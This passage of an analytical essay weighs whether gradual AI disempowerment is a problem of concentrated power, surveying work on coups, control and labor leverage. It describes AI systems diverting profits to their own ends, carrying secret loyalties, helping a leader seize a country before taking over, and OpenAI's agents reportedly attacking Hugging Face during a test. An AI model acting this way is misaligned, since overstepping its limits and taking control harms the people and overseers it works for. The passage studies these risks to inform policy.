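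Officials could do some of this quickly. According to an article in Lawfare, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance without waiting for Congress. They could say they would weigh the benefits and harms of honest joint safety research by companies rather than treat it as automatically illegal. Such guidance would remove an obstacle to an agreement but would not make anyone join one. The Blackburn agreement was already possible, and it still let the stronger firms gain from the others' restraint.

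A law that applied to every developer would deal with this problem, and Amodei now asks for one. His proposals include mandatory testing, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a regulator that could stop the release of a dangerous model. The details would matter a great deal. The Factory Act of 1833 let employers start and stop each child's hours at any point in a fifteen-hour day, and they moved children between shifts so often that inspectors could not tell how long anyone had worked. Parliament closed the gap in 1844 by counting every child's day from the moment the first child started. thezvi fears that an AI company could likewise write a risk report that satisfied the law without revealing much.

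The governments that could pass such laws have rivals of their own. Alberto reported in September, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that President Trump had rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Dafoe's argument is hardest to answer when the competitors are countries, because no parliament can bind both the United States and China as the British Parliament bound the Blackburn mills.

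Still, a state with a large lead has more freedom to slow down, just as a company does. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for the United States to lose its position by slowing down, and thezvi believes the American lead is larger than Amodei allows. These are judgments rather than measurements, but if they are correct, Trump could have decided not to refuse without losing the race. A president with a lead of a few weeks would have had much less freedom.

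## Does naming the interests turn drift into a problem of concentrated power?

Suppose a historian of the 2030s could show that presidents and chief executives could have slowed down but pressed on because it suited them. According to the labor-process reply, the apparent drift would then be an exercise of power, and the remedy would be to redistribute power. This assumes that the people who make the choices also gain the power that everybody else loses. Writers on power concentration disagree about that. Some think drift and concentrated power are the same thing, some think concentrated power is a step toward a wider loss of control, and some think the two are different outcomes.

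### Who would end up with the power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, makes the fullest case for treating drift as concentrated power. It accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that humans would by default still own the companies, data centers and land. These owners would receive the income that used to go to workers, and could have AI systems invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages too, governments could tax those wages, or competition could push them down to the cost of the systems' computing, leaving the systems nothing to save. Most people would therefore lose economic power to the people who own these assets.

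The notes make a similar argument about the state. Their author finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping or the heads of AI companies would lose power to systems that did what they were told. There are few such people, they deal with one another repeatedly, and they could ask honest AI advisers where things were heading. The exception is misaligned AI, which doesn't reliably do what people want. The author guesses, without giving a calculation, that if researchers solve that problem, a future in which everybody loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

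Even this argument keeps much of the drift account. Its author thinks society could drift into concentrated power, because an elite that owns the things that gain value could become extremely powerful without trying to, simply by letting markets and competition run.

*Sense-making about extreme power concentration* separates who ends up with power from whether anybody planned it. Politicians may spend ten years carrying out a plan to turn a democracy into a dictatorship. Power can also concentrate within months without a plan, if companies can't agree to hold back and release extremely persuasive AI before anyone has a defense against it. The post also distinguishes power concentration from a "power shift", in which many actors, none of them human, hold the power.

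An invented economy of a thousand people may make the difference clearer. It produces 1,000 units a year. Everyone earns 0.6 units in wages, and ten owners receive 300 of the 400 units of profit. Then AI takes over all the work and doubles output, so wages disappear and all 2,000 units become profit. In one version, people share this profit in the same proportions as before. In another, the AI systems that manage the money spend 90% of it on purposes of their own.

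| | Ten owners | Other 990 people | AI systems' own purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 306 | 694 | 0 |
| Owners keep control | 1,500 | 500 | 0 |
| AI systems divert 90% | 150 | 50 | 1,800 |

The owners' income rises almost fivefold if they keep control and falls by half if they don't. They could push for AI in the hope of getting 1,500 and end up with 150. They would have acted out of self-interest in both cases, so a historian who proved that motive would not have shown whether they kept control.

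Kulveit and colleagues considered both of the last two rows. They observed that the debate often focused on AI concentrating power among a few people, and asked readers to consider that a lot of power might instead pass to AI systems at the expense of people in general.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) gives a definition that fits the middle case better. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use it to severely disempower most people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Stead and Hobbs point out that a few companies already dominate AI computing equipment. Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

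Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme power concentration would not cover a case in which power passed to a great many AI systems, with no small group in charge. The definition is less clear about intentions. They say somebody has to exercise the power for it to do harm, but they also count large-scale loss of wages as a way of disempowering people. An owner who replaced staff only to save money could therefore contribute to extreme power concentration without wanting power over anyone.

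### Would the owners stay in charge?

The owners in the example keep control only if legal ownership still gives them real power. Kulveit doubts it would. In a reply to the notes, he pointed to Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, whose predecessors collected customs from about the thirteenth century. Kings once had a lot of say in how to spend this money. The authority still collects it in His Majesty's name, but the king no longer decides what happens to it. An AI-run company might similarly earn income for shareholders who have very little say in how anyone uses it.

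Another reader objected that kings had not lost their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II lost his throne, and later British kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to the others. This is a good objection, because it suggests that a violent takeover would be the closer parallel. The kings also lost their power to other people, as did the English landed aristocracy, which lost ground to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution (an example Kulveit and colleagues take from Millidge). Titles and property can stop bringing power, but in these cases another group of humans gained it.

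Kulveit also asked whose wishes a government's AI systems would follow. If they serve the government as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they serve the president personally, the country becomes a dictatorship, and he expects citizens and other parts of the state to fight it. The reply in the notes was that officials would see the problem coming and change the systems' goals. Kulveit had already argued that the people nominally in charge of a large organization often serve it rather than command it. This seems true of many executives, but for the argument to hold here, they would have to keep serving the organization while it took away their power.

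One of Kulveit's co-authors thinks some leaders would eventually give up control to AI. A leader might agree to let an AI system take over in a hundred years in exchange for being rich and powerful until then. Leaders who refused such a deal would fall behind those who took it. Leaders could agree to refuse together, but there is no clearly correct way to divide the gains from cooperating.

Why wouldn't a leader hand over control to a system that kept representing his interests? The co-author expects competition to discourage people from using trustworthy systems because they would perform much worse than untrustworthy ones. Much of the disagreement therefore concerns the size of this performance gap, which nobody has measured for systems powerful enough to run a company or a state. Owners can probably stay in charge if the gap is small, but if it is large, they may have to choose between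 losing to their rivals and losing control to their own systems.

### Concentrated power as a stage

In *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, GideonF (2025) describes eight ways people could lose control for good even if researchers knew how to build AI systems that switch off when told to. Kulveit and three of his co-authors mentored GideonF on the project. In one of the eight, power first becomes concentrated among a few people. A company's board may be the only people able to switch off its AI chief executive, or a dictator may no longer need soldiers who could refuse orders.

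The few people who control the off switch may then give it up. Board members may distrust one another with it, or fear that hackers will use it. They may come to believe that switching off an AI system is wrong. A dictator may prefer an AI successor because he doesn't trust a human one. Concentrated power would then be a stage toward humans losing control, and redistributing power early could help ensure that no small group could hand over control for everyone.

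On another of GideonF's routes, people keep the switch and the legal right to use it as a veto, but they can't afford to, because organizations that ever use it lose business to those that don't. Giving more people a share in that veto would do little good.

Researchers who worry mainly about power concentration describe similar mixtures. According to *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, sees the loss of checks and balances as the main danger. Some of these checks are formal, such as laws and elections. Others exist because many people own capital, can earn money or could take up arms, or because the truth is often more convincing than lies. Losing one check makes it easier to lose the rest.

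In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described how this might look. In her scenario, the United States still holds elections, but parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by big technology companies. Nobody has a job, so voters choose whoever promises the best payments from the state. A few oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment, and voters go along with the arrangement because they are getting richer. Hadshar thought powerful people would probably work toward such an outcome deliberately. But she was unsure how sharply to separate deliberate actors from structural forces, since it may make sense to treat some of those forces as adversaries.

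*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the most deliberate case. Heads of state, military officials or leaders of AI projects could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to one person. They could give AI systems secret loyalties, which those systems would pass on to the next generation they helped design. They could also keep the most capable AI for themselves. If somebody did this, the labor-process reply would seem right, because an identifiable person would have deliberately taken power.

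Yet a discussion of the report considered a case in which AI systems help a leader seize a country because they find him useful in dealing with other countries. The leader would believe he was in charge, but the AI systems would be almost certain to end up in control later. One participant asked whether to count this as a human takeover or an AI takeover. Historians could name the leader and prove his motive, and still be wrong about who had won.

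### Do gradual accounts leave out the fight?

All these scenarios allow for people who don't want to lose their power, but they differ in how much those people do about it. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticized gradual accounts of AI risk for describing a society that slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argued that these accounts remain technologically determinist and neglect conflict and collective action. He directed this at Kulveit and colleagues and at a 2025 account by Kasirzadeh, in which lesser harms from AI accumulate until society collapses.

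The charge of determinism fits *Gradual Disempowerment* only if the term is used broadly, because Kulveit and colleagues attribute the pressure mainly to competition and other incentives. Jedlička does use it broadly in a footnote, to cover scenarios that give priority to technical momentum. That broader charge is fairer, because *Gradual Disempowerment* mostly assumes that AI will keep improving until it can replace people in nearly every role.

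Jedlička's further claim that the paper contains only feedback that makes things worse is not quite right. Kulveit and colleagues describe how societies slowly develop "cultural antibodies" to new dangers such as spam and social media addiction, and they mention boycotts, strikes, protests and revolution. They expect AI to weaken each of these checks, or to change society too quickly for them to work.

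Jedlička's historical examples show that people often resist disruptive machines. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rural workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters bargained and went on strike over AI and other issues. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize. He also expects some people to side with the AI industry because their jobs will depend on it.

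But he concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking often didn't last. He says little about how an uprising would succeed against the automated police and soldiers that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which could detect unrest and stop it early. He also allows that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow a gradual scenario for a long time before anyone revolted.

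His argument about differences between countries has a similar gap. He expects the European Union to cushion job losses better than the United States, and China to control the use of AI more tightly, so he doubts that people everywhere would lose power in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues had feared that if some countries gave up some of the benefits of AI to protect their people, the strongest economies would be the ones whose populations had lost the most power. Jedlička does not show that the more careful countries could keep up.

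Jedlička's better criticism concerns timing. Kulveit and colleagues say a lot about how people would lose their means of resistance and much less about what people would do while they still had them. Jedlička calls a strong early reaction a "social singularity", in which the expectation of very powerful AI changes society so much that people redirect the technology before it arrives. This could happen, and a drift account that ignored it would be too pessimistic, but it would have to happen before resistance stopped working.

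### The leverage machinists had

The machinists in the earlier histories could resist effectively because their employers depended on them. General Electric raised the operators' grade at Lynn after a strike because it could not run the plant without its workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to end this kind of dependence.

A hypothetical factory strike shows how large the change could be. The factory earns its owner $100,000 a day, and its workers demand a raise that would cost $10,000 a day. If a strike stops all production, the owner loses $100,000 a day and has good reason to settle. If AI and robots can keep 95% of production going, the owner loses only $5,000 a day. That is less than the raise would cost, so the owner could let the strike continue indefinitely.

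Partial automation might not have this effect. If the one job that machines can't do is essential to running the factory, the few people who do it could still shut the factory down. They might even have more leverage than before, since the owner could afford to pay a handful of people very well. Workers as a group could lose leverage while these few gained it, but they would lose it too once a machine could do their job.

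Labor is also unusual because nobody can confiscate it. Hadshar points out that a government can lock a person up but can't seize their ability to work as it might seize a house. One reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the related point that someone who loses their savings but can still work needn't starve, while a pensioner who loses a pension might. People who live entirely on investments or state payments therefore depend much more on the government to protect their property or keep paying them.

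Davidson and colleagues note that even dictators rely on the labor of soldiers, officials and a broad workforce, which spreads power through society. Losing that reliance would make a deliberate seizure of power easier, but it would also remove an obstacle to drift, so the point doesn't favor either diagnosis.

A commenter on the *Sense-making* post offered Norway as a counterexample. Norway was already a rich democracy when it began to earn a lot from oil, and it did not become noticeably more authoritarian. People who are already comfortable may have less reason to risk a fight for total control. The example is a fair challenge to Kulveit and colleagues' comparison with states that live on oil. But the commenter admitted that it was a single case and that oil provides far less than 95% of Norway's income. Norwegians also still work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

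Kulveit's co-authors seem to disagree about how new the problem is. In a comment on GideonF's post, David Manheim objected that companies already ignore laws and a few people already hold a great deal of power, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. David Krueger replied that he leaned toward seeing gradual disempowerment as a continuation of older trends, but that David Duvenaud would stress that things change once people become redundant. Labor history should be a fairly good guide if Krueger is right, but if Duvenaud is right, it may be a good guide only until employers stop needing workers.

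This affects how long people can safely wait. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests putting off much of the work on this risk, because a gradual process would give people time to understand it and respond, with powerful AI to help them. That would make sense if their ability to respond stayed the same. If they are gradually losing it, they could understand the problem much better in ten years but be able to do much less about it.

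### Wanting an outcome and controlling it

Another limit of the histories concerns employers. When managers at Lynn failed to get the control they wanted over the work, the machinists kept it, whereas an AI developer can lose control without any other person gaining it.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is an example. According to OpenAI's August 2026 *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, it lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI had an obvious interest in knowing how well its systems could hack, but it did not seek an attack on another company.

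A labor historian could still usefully ask who made the decisions and who was harmed. OpenAI chose to run the test and chose its safeguards, and another company suffered the consequences. These facts matter for deciding who was responsible, but they don't make the attack an exercise of OpenAI's power if power means, as Stead and Hobbs define it, the ability to secure the outcomes one favors.

The incident also fell far short of permanent disempowerment. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had identified them, and people regained control within days. GideonF's scenarios begin with systems that shut down when asked. People lose control anyway because they no longer dare to shut the systems down or can no longer afford to. A developer could fix the faults that led to the Hugging Face attack and still face that problem.

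### What would each diagnosis recommend?

Someone who thinks a few people are taking power will want to spread it more widely. Someone who blames competition will want rules that bind all the competitors, and someone who fears that owners will lose control of their systems will want better ways to control them. These aims sometimes conflict:

| | If a few people are gaining power | If competition drives the change | If owners are losing control of their systems |
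|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust action | weakens dominant companies | may create more rivals and a faster race | may leave more companies with systems they can't control |
| Worker and public representation | gives other people a say | helps mainly if it covers every rival | helps while people can still stop the systems |
| Limits on deployment | can keep AI out of armies and other key posts | work if rivals accept them too | reduce the harm a system can do |
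| Alignment research | may strengthen whoever gives the orders | makes it safer, and more tempting, to hand over decisions | deals with the problem directly |

The conflict is sharpest over antitrust. Davidson and colleagues worry about a single AI project whose systems are far more capable than anyone else's. In their fictional example, the US government merges frontier AI development into one project to protect national security, and the project's head uses its AI systems to seize the country. Several competing projects would make this harder. But a single project has no domestic rivals to race against, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a few powerful people may find it easier to coordinate than a large and varied group. Breaking up the biggest developer could therefore reduce the risk of a coup but increase the pressure to hand decisions to AI.

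Representation fits the labor-process reply best, and it could change what a company buys if its executives have a real choice. A law giving workers a say in every company would also keep the more careful companies from losing business to domestic rivals. Public representation is less certain to help. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would serve citizens better in the long run, because AI could influence the culture that shapes their votes.

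They do support measures such as compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI systems owning assets, and progressive taxes on revenue from AI. But they expect these to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs a company, the more it gains by evading the rule, and countries that adopt strict rules may fall behind those that don't.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers a more lasting form of redistribution. The state would tax AI and use the money to give everyone investments, of which they could spend only the returns, so their income would not depend on a new government decision each year. In the invented economy, equal shares would give each person 2 units if people kept control of the money, twice the average before AI. If AI systems diverted 90% of it, each person would get 0.2, a third of the old wage. Redistribution would make the outcome more equal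 in both cases, but most people would be better off than before only if people kept control.

Alignment research has the opposite weakness. A system that reliably followed its owner's wishes might have spared OpenAI the attack on Hugging Face, but it would also suit anyone who wanted an army that never refused an order. One reader of the coup report suggested training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, as developers already train them to refuse to help build bombs. Another reader worried that if values built so deeply into a system turned out to be wrong, people might be unable to correct them.

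Some measures seem worth taking whichever diagnosis is correct. Davidson and colleagues recommend checking AI systems for hidden loyalties, monitoring them for suspicious behavior, and preventing insiders from tampering with their training. These measures could help against both human plotters and misaligned AI. But Hadshar sees a possible drawback to checking for hidden loyalties. A well-meaning company might build one in so that it could disable its systems if a government misused them to seize power, and an audit would remove that protection. Government oversight of AI companies raises a similar problem, because it makes a coup by a company less likely but gives officials more power to abuse.

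### What would tell them apart?

The growing wealth of AI owners would not settle whether drift is a problem of concentrated power. A drift account also predicts that owners will gain at first, because firms would adopt AI for profit. Evidence about whether the owners can still get what they want would be more useful.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labor and capital, as well as how much AI systems spend without supervision and what fraction of major corporate decisions they mainly make. These figures would be useful, but a high number would not always mean that owners had lost power. An owner whose AI system makes every decision as the owner would wish has delegated a lot of work but lost little power.

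Useful evidence would come from companies whose owners tried to make their AI systems do something less profitable. If the systems complied and the company survived, the owners had both control and a real choice, as the labor-process reply supposes. If the systems complied but the company lost its business to less careful rivals, the owners had control but competition left them little choice. If the systems carried on as before, or nobody understood them well enough to give the order, the owners had lost control, even if they were making a lot of money.

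Comparing companies with different decision-makers would test whether redistributing power changes how companies use AI. If worker-owned companies used AI much as their rivals did, competition or the technology would be a likelier explanation than the interests of executives. If they used it differently and stayed in business, executives at the rival companies would have had a choice too. The companies would need to be in the same market and have access to similar systems, because a cooperative with loyal local customers may be able to make choices that a software exporter can't.

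*Sense-making about extreme power concentration* suggests asking whether some actor is consciously trying to concentrate power, or whether the concentration results from a system in which nobody is trying to. Internal records such as letters and memos could answer this for a company or a government, much as they helped Noble with machine tools. They would be less useful for finding out who ended up in control, because people who write memos usually assume that they are in control themselves.
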